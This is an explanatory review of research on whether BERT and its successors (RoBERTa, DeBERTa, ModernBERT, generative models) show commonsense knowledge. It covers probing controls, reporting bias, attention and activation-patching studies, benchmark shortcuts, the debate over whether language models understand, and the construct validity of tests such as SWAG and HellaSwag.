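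A model can fail before fine-tuning because a question's wording is unfamiliar, or succeed afterward because it learned the task from the examples. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, designed controls for both problems. They tested BERT without fine-tuning and then with growing numbers of examples. On the same examples, they trained a baseline that used GloVe word vectors and had none of BERT's pretraining. They also removed or garbled most of the wording, so that a question about whether a person of 24 is younger than one of 55 became little more than "24 [MASK] 55".

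If BERT succeeds because of pretraining, it should learn from fewer examples than the baseline and do worse when the wording is removed. In the tasks below, its pretrained layers stayed frozen and only the small network that predicts the hidden word was trained further.

| Task | Chance | BERT-Large, untrained | BERT-Large, best after training | Baseline, best after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
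| Which of two people is older | 50% | 50% | 57% | 79% |
| Which of two objects is larger | 50% | 52% | 66% | 74% |
| Whether "not" fits between opposites | 50% | 51% | 82% | 80% |
| Whether something is always, sometimes or never true | 20% | 22% | 55% | 56% |
| Which category two things share | 33% | 53% | 57% | 47% |

Only the last task shows a clear benefit from BERT's pretraining. In one of its questions, the model must choose what a ferry and a floatplane both are (a vehicle). BERT was well above chance on this task before fine-tuning and improved little afterwards. On the "always or never" task, BERT gained 33 points from fine-tuning and reached 55%, but the baseline reached the same accuracy. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models learned most of this task from the fine-tuning examples. Without the controls, BERT's score might have looked like evidence of knowledge from pretraining.

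Another task has the same format as CommonsenseQA and involves fine-tuning the whole network. One question asks what is usually located at hand and used for writing, with "pen", "spoon" and "computer" as choices. BERT-Large reached 75%, well above the 49% of a model without its pretraining. However, removing most of the wording from the questions barely changed its learning curve. BERT probably had useful knowledge of pens and writing, but the result does not show that it understood that both conditions had to hold.

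A failure in these tests is weaker evidence than a success, because the wording may not have been the best for BERT. Talmor and colleagues chose the wording that worked best on average across several models. Question format still affects newer models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on questions about causes where the right answer contradicts common sense. The models were nearly always right when choosing between options A and B, but gave confident wrong answers to many such questions when they had to say yes or no.

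### Reporting bias

The "always or never" task includes the statement that a rhinoceros has fur. The right answer is "never", but few people have reason to write that down, which is an example of reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, trace the idea to Gordon and Van Durme, who pointed out in 2013 that people rarely write down common facts and concentrate on what is unusual. A writer is more likely to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white. A model that learns from word frequencies could therefore get a distorted picture of the world.

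Colour is convenient for measuring the effect because researchers can compare a model's predictions with both text and human judgments. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that language models' colour predictions followed the text more closely than they followed human perception. Without further training, the models on average exaggerated the bias in the text. They performed worst on objects that have a single typical colour, perhaps because people seldom need to mention it.

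Reporting bias matters for multiple-choice tests because they ask for the most plausible answer. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that this bias makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones, although models overcome it to some extent by generalising. Liu and colleagues found that very large models overcome some of the bias about colour, while earlier work had repeatedly found that smaller models such as RoBERTa amplify it. People who depend on language for some of their knowledge can have similar gaps, as when blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflect what sighted people leave unsaid.

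Fine-tuning could in principle correct the bias, since labelled questions state what people usually take for granted. But on the "always or never" test, BERT did no better than the baseline after 1,000 labelled examples, which is not encouraging.

### Links between concepts inside BERT

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* looks for knowledge inside BERT-Base using CommonsenseQA, whose questions start from pairs of related concepts in ConceptNet. For example, in a question about where to stand on a river to see water falling, the question concept is "river" and the answer is "bridge".

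Each of BERT-Base's 12 layers runs 12 attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own attention weights. For each head, the researchers compared the weights from the right answer to all the words in the question. They counted the head as correct if the largest weight went to the question concept. In this example, the right answer is "bridge" and the question concept is "river". A head with random weights would be correct 10.5% of the time.

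For each head in the top layer, they then checked whether the choice with the strongest link to the question concept was also the model's answer.

| Measure | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head links the answer to the question concept | 46.8% | 49.2% | 10.5% |
| Average over all 144 heads | 12.4% | 17.4% | 10.5% |
| Most strongly linked choice is the model's answer | 28.4% | 45.9% | 20% |
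| Accuracy on the questions | 39.2% | 58.6% | 20% |

(In the last two rows, the frozen model has a trained output layer.)

The best head was almost as good before fine-tuning as after it, so the link comes mainly from pretraining. Only about 16% of the pairs of question and answer concepts in the test also occur in the training questions, which also suggests this. Fine-tuning strengthened such links in other heads and made them match the model's answers more closely. Similarly, in the last row, a simple output layer on frozen BERT achieved half of the fine-tuned model's lead over chance.

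The links also correlate with correct answers. When none of the 12 heads in the top layer gave the right choice the strongest link to the question concept, the model answered 20.9% of the questions correctly. When all 12 did, which happened for only 36 questions, it answered every one correctly. The researchers conclude that BERT uses relevant commonsense knowledge rather than superficial patterns.

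They also checked whether simple association could explain the links by counting how often each answer choice appeared in the same document as the question concept, across a million Wikipedia documents. Picking the choice with the highest count would give the right answer to only 18.2% of the questions, slightly below chance. BERT could still have learned subtler associations, such as which words occur in similar phrases.

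### Do the links explain the answers?

A word with a high attention weight can still have little effect if its value vector is very small. The researchers cite this kind of objection and add a second measure, the attribution score, which estimates how much the model's output depends on each weight. With this measure, the most strongly linked choice matched the model's answer 35.7% of the time, still above chance, while links to the [CLS] token, which the researchers used for comparison, matched it 29.8% of the time. The gap was much wider with attention weights, at 45.9% to 18.9%.

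A strong correlation does not show which way the cause runs. The top layer might give the right choice a strong link because the layers below have already identified it as the best. Results from different layers support this concern. When the researchers attached the output layer to layer 11 instead of layer 12, accuracy was 56.5%, only two points lower, but the match between links and answers in that layer was just 26.7%. BERT could therefore answer nearly as well without the top layer's strong links. According to the paper, the links account for only part of the knowledge useful for the task.

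The researchers intervened by switching off attention heads. Accuracy fell faster when they began with the heads whose links best identified the right choice. This suggests that those heads matter, but switching off a head removes everything it does, not only the link between two concepts. The researchers ranked the heads by attribution scores, which already reflect influence on the output, so the ranking may have put influential heads first whatever they contributed.

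Answering a question also requires much more than linking two concepts, since the distractors "waterfall" and "valley" are related to "river" in the same way as "bridge". If the link from "bridge" is strongest, something in the calculation other than that relation must have made it so, and the attention weights do not show what it was.

### Causal tests on models like BERT

A more precise method, now usually called activation patching, is to replace one internal vector and see whether the answer changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to move from correlations to causes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, applies it to multiple-choice questions, changing either the symbol or the content of the correct answer to find which parts of a model process each. However, such work mostly concerns models that read from left to right, and *Towards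 Transparent AI* (2025) presents the study of internal mechanisms as particularly well suited to them.

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, applied the method to BERT and its relatives, without fine-tuning. They used 200 pairs of Winograd sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't successful", where changing "successful" to "available" changes the answer from Paul to George. They ran the model on both sentences, then moved the vector for one word in one layer from the second run into the first. The effect of the swap is:

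E = (P(Paul) / P(George) before the swap) / (P(Paul) / P(George) after it)

For example, if the swap changed the probabilities from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio would fall from 3 to 0.5, and E would be 6. An E of 1 means that the swap did not change the model's preference.

Before fine-tuning, BERT-Large preferred the right name in both sentences of only 15.5% of the pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The word that differed between the two sentences shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 65.0% of the pairs, where chance would be 50%. Pretraining had therefore given BERT some sensitivity to the situation, but usually not enough to change its answer.

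Yamakoshi and colleagues studied mainly the largest version of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same attention parameters in every layer. It got both sentences right in 31.5% of the pairs, and the main analysis covered these pairs. Swapping the changed word's vector in the early layers reversed the model's preference. In the middle layers, the information spread to other parts of the sentence, such as "tried to call", and from layer 9 it also affected the vectors for the two names. A fairly small group of attention heads carried this information.

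Two controls make it less likely that the model was only reacting to particular words. Swapping vectors between sentences with synonyms, such as "available" and "accessible", had no significant effect. When one name was made plural, so that grammar alone was enough to find the answer, the information travelled more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun. The model apparently combined the changed word with the rest of the situation, which is closer to reasoning than a link between two concepts.

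The largest RoBERTa model showed a similar pattern, but the smaller models did not. The experiment tested only what the models learned in pretraining, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning on commonsense questions strengthens this process or teaches BERT to answer without it.

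## What changes when the same design gets more pretraining?

Comparing BERT with its successors can test the explanations for its scores. If BERT did badly because pretraining had taught it too little about the world, a similar model with more pretraining should score higher on every benchmark. If it did badly on HellaSwag because it could not tell GPT's writing from a person's, the gains should be largest on benchmarks where a machine wrote the wrong answers.

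### What RoBERTa changed

Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) repeated BERT's pretraining with different settings and concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Their model has 24 layers, like BERT-Large.

| | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Updates | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per update | 256 | about 8,000 |
| Sequences in total | 0.26 billion | about 4 billion |
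| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Pretraining tasks | Masked language modelling, next sentence prediction | Masked language modelling |

RoBERTa was trained without next sentence prediction because smaller test models did about as well without it. On MNLI, a language inference test, one such model scored 84.7% when trained without next sentence prediction and 84.0% when trained with it, even though both tasks use pairs of texts.

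Adding text helped less than training longer and with better settings. BERT-Large scored 86.6% on MNLI. RoBERTa scored 89.0% with BERT's original text, 89.3% with ten times as much text and the same number of updates, and 90.2% with that larger text and five times as many updates. The first gain reflects longer training as well as better settings, since that run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's.

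The next table compares the two models on three commonsense tests. The SWAG scores are for development questions and come from *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists RoBERTa's score from the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard. The HellaSwag scores come from Zellers and colleagues' own leaderboard. The last two columns use the common scale, where guessing scores 0 and the human score is 1.

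| Benchmark | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | Human | BERT, common scale | RoBERTa, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.9% | 72.1% | 88.9% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | 85.2% | 95.6% | 0.32 | 0.85 |

RoBERTa's HellaSwag score appeared on the leaderboard in July 2019, about two months after BERT-Large's, and was 38 points higher. That gain overstates the effect of the extra pretraining, since BERT-Large scored low partly because HellaSwag used it to filter the questions. The 16-point gain on CommonsenseQA is a cleaner measure because BERT wasn't used to filter that test.

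RoBERTa also generalized better to unfamiliar activities. It scored 87.3% on HellaSwag's familiar categories and 83.1% on the new ones, so it kept 93% of its margin over chance, compared with 81% for BERT.

### ALBERT and DeBERTa

Later encoders improved on RoBERTa by changing the design or the pretraining task. According to *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022), ALBERT replaces next sentence prediction with a harder task, judging whether two passages are in the right order. Its largest version scored 81.2% on CommonsenseQA's development questions, compared with the 76.7% that Xu and colleagues measured for RoBERTa. Development scores tend to be four or five points higher than test scores on this benchmark. On HellaSwag, OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag* lists 88% for ALBERT and 93% for a version of DeBERTa.

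DeBERTa keeps a word's content and its position in separate vectors, so attention can depend on how far apart two words are. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained it on about half as much text as RoBERTa, and it still scored 90.8% on SWAG. So the amount of pretraining is only part of the reason these models improved.

### The billion-hour forecast

In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues estimated how much pretraining a model would need to match people on their test. They plotted existing models' accuracy against the computation used to pretrain them, fitted a straight line with computation on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to human accuracy. They estimated that, without algorithmic improvements, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a fast graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years on a single card.

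RoBERTa closed 78% of the gap between BERT-Large and people with far less computing time than forecast. Liu and colleagues ran 100,000 updates on 1,024 Nvidia V100 processors in about a day, or roughly 25,000 processor-hours. At the same speed, the full 500,000 updates would take about 123,000 processor-hours, one eight-thousandth of the forecast. A V100 is faster than the card in the forecast, but even if it were five times as fast, the full run would still take less than a thousandth of the forecast computing time.

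A model matched the human score on HellaSwag in 2022. In *Task Compass*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained DeBERTaV3-Large, a later version of DeBERTa, on a mixture of language tasks before fine-tuning it on HellaSwag. Three of these models voting together scored 95.94% on the test questions, against 95.60% for people. The human figure comes from 400 questions and could be off by about two points, so this is a tie. Fine-tuning DeBERTaV3-Large on HellaSwag alone already gave 95.1% on the validation questions. He and colleagues needed about 46,000 V100-hours to pretrain the original DeBERTa-Large. Even if the later version needed ten times as many, that would be less than a two-thousandth of the forecast.

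The forecast applied only "without algorithmic improvements", which partly explains why it was wrong. DeBERTa's changes were algorithmic, but RoBERTa's were mostly more training, larger batches and more text, so the condition explains less of the error in RoBERTa's case.

The line itself was probably a bigger problem. It relied on a handful of models with different designs, and those that took the most compute to pretrain included BERT-Large, whose score the filter had pushed down. A low score at that end flattens the line and makes the predicted date of human accuracy much later. There was also little reason to expect a straight line. Two sizes of Grover, a language model from the University of Washington, joined the leaderboard on the same day as RoBERTa with scores of 57.2% and 75.4%, so a single step up in size within one family could add 18 points.

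### Giving the model facts to consult

Xu and colleagues tried to improve CommonsenseQA scores by looking up information for each question instead of enlarging the model. Their system, KEAR, adds text from three sources to each question and answer choice:

- a fact about the choice from ConceptNet, preferably one that links it to the question concept
- dictionary definitions of the question concept and the choice
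- similar questions from training sets, with their right answers

The encoder then scores each choice from the [CLS] vector, as BERT does. The table shows the effect on DeBERTaV3-Large, using the best of three runs on the development questions.

| Added text | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | |
| Definitions | 85.1% | 0.5 |
| ConceptNet facts | 86.7% | 2.1 |
| Similar training questions | 87.1% | 2.5 |
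| All three | 91.2% | 6.6 |

KEAR scored 89.4% on the test questions with a majority vote of 39 models, while a single model scored 86.1%. The human score was 88.9%, but it comes from only 100 questions, so KEAR's half-point lead is too small to show that it outperforms people.

The results only partly support the idea that KEAR supplied facts the encoder lacked. Definitions barely helped, so the encoder had evidently already learned most of the words well enough. The similar questions helped most. DeBERTa's accuracy was 87.0% when Xu and colleagues took them only from CommonsenseQA's own training set, almost the same as with questions from 17 datasets. The model was also fine-tuned on that training set, yet it still benefited from having the same information in the input. Some of what looks like missing knowledge may therefore be knowledge that the model fails to use.

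The ConceptNet facts have a different problem. Four of the five choices normally come from ConceptNet, and the fifth, written by a crowd worker, is always wrong. TAU-NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that a system with access to ConceptNet may be able to rule out the crowd worker's choice and choose from only four.

Both examples Xu and colleagues discuss fit this warning. One question asks what treat a dog will enjoy, and the choices are salad, petted, affection, bone and lots of attention. ConceptNet links "dog" to every choice except "salad". Xu and colleagues say that the graph rules out salad because dogs don't desire it, but the model could equally use the missing link to identify the choice the worker invented. If the original model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong choices, eliminating one of them could add up to 3.9 points, more than the 2.1 that the ConceptNet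 facts added.

The training questions could also reveal answers, because CommonsenseQA's questions come in groups of three that share answer choices but have different correct answers. If KEAR retrieves another question from the same group, a model could learn to rule out that question's answer. Xu and colleagues did not test for either shortcut, so KEAR's gain is an upper limit on how much the added knowledge helped.

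### Encoders since 2024

Developers returned to BERT's design in 2024 with ModernBERT. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ettin, pairs of encoders and left-to-right decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair are the same size and train on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens.

After fine-tuning on MNLI, the encoders clearly outperformed the decoders. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2%, while a 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2%. ModernBERT's large version scored 90.8%, and Ettin's 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3%. RoBERTa had scored 90.2% in 2019, so training on much more text has brought only a small gain on this test.

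Weller and colleagues did not fine-tune these encoders on the commonsense benchmarks, but they tested both encoders and decoders on HellaSwag without task-specific training. The decoders did much better, scoring 54.3% at 400 million parameters and 62.9% at 1 billion. The comparison favours decoders, because an encoder has to score text by filling in masks at the end of a sequence, which it was not designed to do. Still, the decoder with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 22 points below a fine-tuned RoBERTa about a third its size. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag's questions evidently teaches a model a great deal, whether about everyday events or about how the test's right and wrong endings differ.

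### Where generative models stand

Large generative models now match or exceed the human scores without fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten solved examples in the prompt, according to OpenAI's March 2023 entry on the HellaSwag leaderboard. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 93.3% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two 2024 models still top the site's list, apparently because developers of newer models seldom report HellaSwag any more. Cloudflare is an exception. Its model card gives 99.1%, according to LLM Reference, another tracking site, which recorded the score in October 2026.

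On CommonsenseQA, HyperAI's *common sense reasoning on commonsenseqa* lists 90.4% for PaLM 2, citing Google's technical report. The archive page *BERT-LARGE* lists 92.5% as the best score, achieved by GPT-4o with a special prompting method. For SWAG, the same page still lists DeBERTa's 90.8% as the best result.

### More knowledge, or better detection of machine text?

CommonsenseQA provides the best evidence that later models did more than detect machine-written text. Its answer options are not machine-written, and RoBERTa scored close to chance when Branco and colleagues trained it on the options alone. RoBERTa's lead over BERT must therefore come mainly from how it relates the options to the question. RoBERTa also kept a large lead over BERT on COPA after both models trained on mirrored questions.

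Gains on other tests with human-written options support the same conclusion. The table compares BERT-Large with the best single model from Zhang and colleagues, which trained on 14 datasets before fine-tuning on each test. Its scores are for validation questions.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong answers | BERT-Large | DeBERTaV3-Large, multi-task | Change on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
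| Social IQa | People | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Cosmos QA | People | 67.1% | 88.8% | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| PIQA | People | 66.8% | 88.3% | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| HellaSwag | GPT | 47.3% | 96.1% | 0.32 to 1.01 |

Recognizing GPT's style could help a model on HellaSwag, where the gain was largest, but would not help on the first three tests, where people wrote the wrong answers. However, wrong answers written by people contain cues of their own, and BERT was also used to filter the PIQA questions.

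The difference between HellaSwag's two text sources is a more specific sign that models detect machine-written endings. RoBERTa gained 23 points over BERT on the video captions but 46 on the WikiHow passages, where longer endings make machine-written text easier to recognise. GPT-4 also did better on WikiHow, scoring above humans there (98.0% to 96.5%) but below them on the captions (90.1% to 94.0%). But a longer passage also gives a model more information about what should happen next, and because WikiHow is a public website, the right endings may have been in some of these models' pretraining text.

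DeBERTaV3's pretraining is also relevant because it uses a method from an earlier encoder, ELECTRA, that directly trains the model to detect machine-written words. A small network replaces some of the words in a text, and the main model learns to spot the replacements. ELECTRA-Large, which has about as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, beat it by six points on HellaSwag, though ELECTRA had been trained on an additional dataset. It also beat RoBERTa by almost five points on CommonsenseQA, which has no machine-written text to detect. The method seems to produce a better model in general, so it is hard to say how much of the HellaSwag gain came from detection.

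Part of the gain may also come from a better ability to relate two texts, so "more knowledge" is too simple an explanation. Xu and colleagues list 73.0% on CommonsenseQA's development questions for a fine-tuned GPT-3. RoBERTa-Large scored 76.7%, although GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters and presumably stores many more facts. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which the Ettin results show can be a handicap after fine-tuning. The encoders that do well on CommonsenseQA also tend to do well on MNLI, where the text itself supplies most of the information.

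To separate these explanations on HellaSwag, researchers would need to test each model with and without the context, as Chizhov and colleagues did with newer models in their audit. The leaderboard only has scores for complete questions, so it doesn't show how much of RoBERTa's 38-point gain depended on the context.

Very high scores may also reflect something other than the plausibility of the endings. The official answer is the ending a person originally wrote, and on about 4% of the questions a majority of five people did not choose it. A model that scores 99.1% must choose it on most of those questions. Some of the human errors may be careless, but where people sincerely prefer another ending, plausibility alone would not lead a model to the official one.

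## Does success through statistical patterns rule out understanding?

Researchers who agree about BERT's scores can still disagree about whether such a model understands anything. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a review of the dispute, cites a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers. In the survey, 51% agreed that a generative model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power, and 49% disagreed. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "understand" means.

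### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it receives. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Because the intentions concern things outside language, BERT's pretraining text contains the expressions but not the intentions.

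They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

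Today's chatbots respond to such a plea with usable advice, so the story is no longer a good guide to what language models can do. But they aren't a clean test of the argument. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that developers now also train leading models on human preference judgments, which carry information about successful communication that raw text lacks.

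Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without an object to point to. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and it would still be a stamp, roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, meaning comes mainly from relations between concepts. A model can learn many of these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like.

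Other replies accept that reference matters but question whether each speaker needs direct contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name. A model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to things in the same way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that simple linear transformations can closely align vectors from a text model with vectors from an image model, which suggests that text preserves some of the structure of the visible world. Structure alone may not determine what the words refer to, though, just as you may not be able to tell which city an accurate but untitled street plan shows.

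Part of the dispute is about definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that Bender and Koller's definition of understanding excludes systems that deal only with form. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is only reference, a text model's representations are meaningless unless they acquire reference indirectly. If meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, they may carry some meaning. "Morning star" and "evening star", for example, both refer to Venus but differ in sense.

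Cheng and Cotterell give the sceptics some mathematical support. They measure how much uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M remains after a listener receives the utterance U, and divide it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here C is the context, which includes the physical situation and the earlier conversation. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context. The second is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!", and half the time this means "bring me a slab" and half the time "watch out for that slab". The word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, so a listener who has only the word can't be right more than half the time on average. If the context always makes the meaning clear, the first term is zero and the second is one bit.

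More training text cannot raise this limit, but a person given the word without the scene faces the same limit. It comes from missing information about a particular situation, whereas a commonsense test provides a written description of the situation, and the task is to judge what is plausible. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT could learn how everyday events usually go.

Bender and Koller say their claim does not cover models trained further on labelled tasks, such as fine-tuned BERT, because the labels can contain information about meaning. Social IQa's labels record people's judgments about motives and reactions. SWAG's labels add less to what the text already provides, because the right ending is usually the next caption. For fine-tuned models, Bender and Koller rely on experiments such as Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. They also concede that BERT "has probably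 learned something about meaning", though they consider what it learned an incomplete reflection of meaning.

### Do people model the world while BERT matches words?

The HellaSwag paper makes a different argument, which does not depend on a definition of meaning. When people read about a woman chasing a dog to give it a bath, they can infer that the dog is dry, has no soap on it and does not want to be washed, so it may run off again once it is wet. Zellers and colleagues suggest that people answer HellaSwag questions by modelling such states of the world. According to the paper, BERT often chooses "lexical false friends", endings whose words fit the topic but not the situation.

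They also give a reason why more text might not fix this. One wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Because of reporting bias, a model might need an exponential number of examples to learn that this is a bad idea, whereas a person can reject the advice by imagining the traffic.

The shuffling tests on SWAG support the claim about BERT, since it needed little information about who did what to whom. The claim about people has less support, because Zellers and colleagues measured how often people were right but not how they reached their answers. BERT's errors also don't reliably show how it got other questions right. Matching words may explain why it chose an ending about a plane in the question about homework excuses, but it may have used better information on questions it got right.

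The two methods are also compatible. Yamakoshi and colleagues' experiments on ALBERT suggest that word prediction can produce something like a simple model of a situation, at least in some networks and for some sentences.

Mitchell and Krakauer say that a mental model should need little data, represent causes and allow predictions about what would happen if something changed. They compare human understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of planets fairly well, so accurate prediction does not prove that someone has a causal model. Most items in SWAG and HellaSwag ask only for the likely next event. For an item about bathing a dog, a follow-up question about what would happen if the dog liked baths would be a better test of a causal model.

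### When does an association count as knowledge?

Some associations are part of common sense. Someone who knows that people usually play a piano when they sit down at one knows something about everyday life, even if they cannot explain how a piano works. Piantadosi and Hill argue similarly that a model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters for delivery has already learned part of what "stamp" means. This fits Davis and Marcus's view that commonsense conclusions are usually reasonable rather than certain.

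How much an association is worth depends on what it connects. In the piano question from SWAG, a model could rely on any of these:

- Machine-written endings tend to have an odd style. This is a fact about the dataset.
- "Piano" often occurs near "music". This reflects something about pianos, but it favours a wrong ending in which music plays.
- People who sit down at a piano often put their fingers on the keys next. This is knowledge about the order of events.
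- Pressing the keys makes the sound. This is knowledge about a cause, and it also helps with a question about a piano whose keys are stuck.

The case for treating associations as knowledge is strong for the third kind and weak for the first. SWAG scores do not show how often BERT used each kind.

Sceptics can reply that an association often leaves out a direction or a condition. Knives and sharpening stones do belong together, but BERT preferred an ending in which a man smooths the stone with a knife. Such errors show that BERT's knowledge was incomplete or badly used, but not that the associations it had learned were false or worthless. BERT also kept most of its accuracy on COPA after training on mirrored questions.

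### Is understanding a matter of degree or kind?

Piantadosi and Hill think that understanding can grow gradually. People had a meaningful concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry made the concept richer. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* also treats understanding as something that comes in degrees and that behaviour can reveal. It defines "deep" understanding as human-like. On such a view, BERT could understand a little about pianos without understanding them as a pianist does.

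Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is a category error to say that language models understand, whether the models form concepts like those of people, or whether enormous systems of correlations could serve the same function in another way. They suggest that AI may have produced "new modes of understanding", suited to problems that require large amounts of recorded knowledge. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, similarly propose that language models build their own form of understanding from text. But in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand*, Krakauer compares the models to an abacus and a mechanical library, and warns against confusing having such a tool with understanding.

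These views avoid a choice between full understanding and none, but they can easily become untestable. If every success shows some degree of understanding and every strange error shows a new kind, no result can count against the claim. Mitchell and Krakauer call for new tests that reveal how a system reaches its answers. They also ask whether it will still make sense to call correlations "shortcuts" if they produce abilities equivalent to human understanding. The word still fits the correlations BERT used on the argument test, because its accuracy fell to chance when they no longer helped.

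### Three questions that experiments can answer

Of these positions, only the strict argument about form implies that statistical learning is incompatible with understanding. Whether a model understands depends on what it has learned and how it uses it. "Does BERT have common sense?" combines three questions that need different experiments.

| Question | Experiments that bear on it | Main difficulty |
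|---|---|---|
| Is the knowledge in the model? | Testing without fine-tuning or with few examples, beside a baseline that has no pretraining | Unfamiliar wording can hide knowledge, and word frequencies can imitate it |
| Does the model use it to answer? | Changing the context so that the right answer changes, or swapping vectors inside the model | The changed question may be harder, or the swap may disturb other information |
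| Would the model use it in new situations? | Testing on new activities, other datasets and other kinds of task | The new test may use another format or another standard for the right answer |

A single misleading word could stop BERT from completing a factual statement that it otherwise got right. A model may also use its knowledge well on one dataset and fail on another because fine-tuning taught it to use that knowledge only in a particular format. A model may therefore score well without using the relevant knowledge, or score poorly despite having it.

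The HellaSwag paper contains evidence on all three questions. BERT's fast start on SWAG is evidence about what it had learned before fine-tuning, the tests with missing or shuffled text are evidence about what information it needed to answer, and the new activity categories are evidence about how well it generalises. Zellers and colleagues' phrase "rapid surface learners" covers all three, although the results are not equally strong. None of these experiments can settle Bender and Koller's concern about reference, because a text-only test does not check whether a model can pick out the object a word refers to, such as an actual coconut.

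### Do the tests measure common sense?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use tests to study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide it into several parts, most of which apply directly to SWAG:

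- **Face validity:** the test looks like a measure of the ability. SWAG does well here, because its questions plainly concern everyday events.
- **Content validity:** the test covers all the important aspects of the ability. SWAG covers little beyond what happens next in a video.
- **Convergent validity:** scores agree with those on tests of similar abilities. BERT nearly matched people on SWAG but got only a third of the way from chance to the human score on HellaSwag.
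- **Discriminant validity:** scores do not follow some unrelated ability. BERT's success without the context suggests that SWAG partly measures the detection of machine-written text.
- **Predictive validity:** scores forecast later performance, ideally outside the test.

(One model's results on two tests are only a hint about convergent validity, which requires a comparison across many models.)

Gevers and Daelemans made such a comparison with 23 newer models. They expected Social IQa to best predict performance on social tasks, and HellaSwag and PIQA to best predict performance on tasks about events and physical actions. After accounting for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of test, they found little evidence of this pattern. Corrected versions of the benchmarks did not predict performance much better than the originals, so removing bad questions does not by itself make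 a test a good measure of common sense. Some tasks were small, with as few as 31 questions, and the models came from only six families.

According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ernest Davis's 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, reviewed 139 benchmarks based on text, images, video or simulations. It found problems across the field, including unreliable labels, narrow coverage and unclear definitions of what the tests measure. Chizhov and colleagues add that poor questions were common in the text-based tests. Without a clear definition of what a test measures, it is hard to say whether unreliable labels, which can make a good model look worse, matter more than narrow coverage, which can make a limited model look better.

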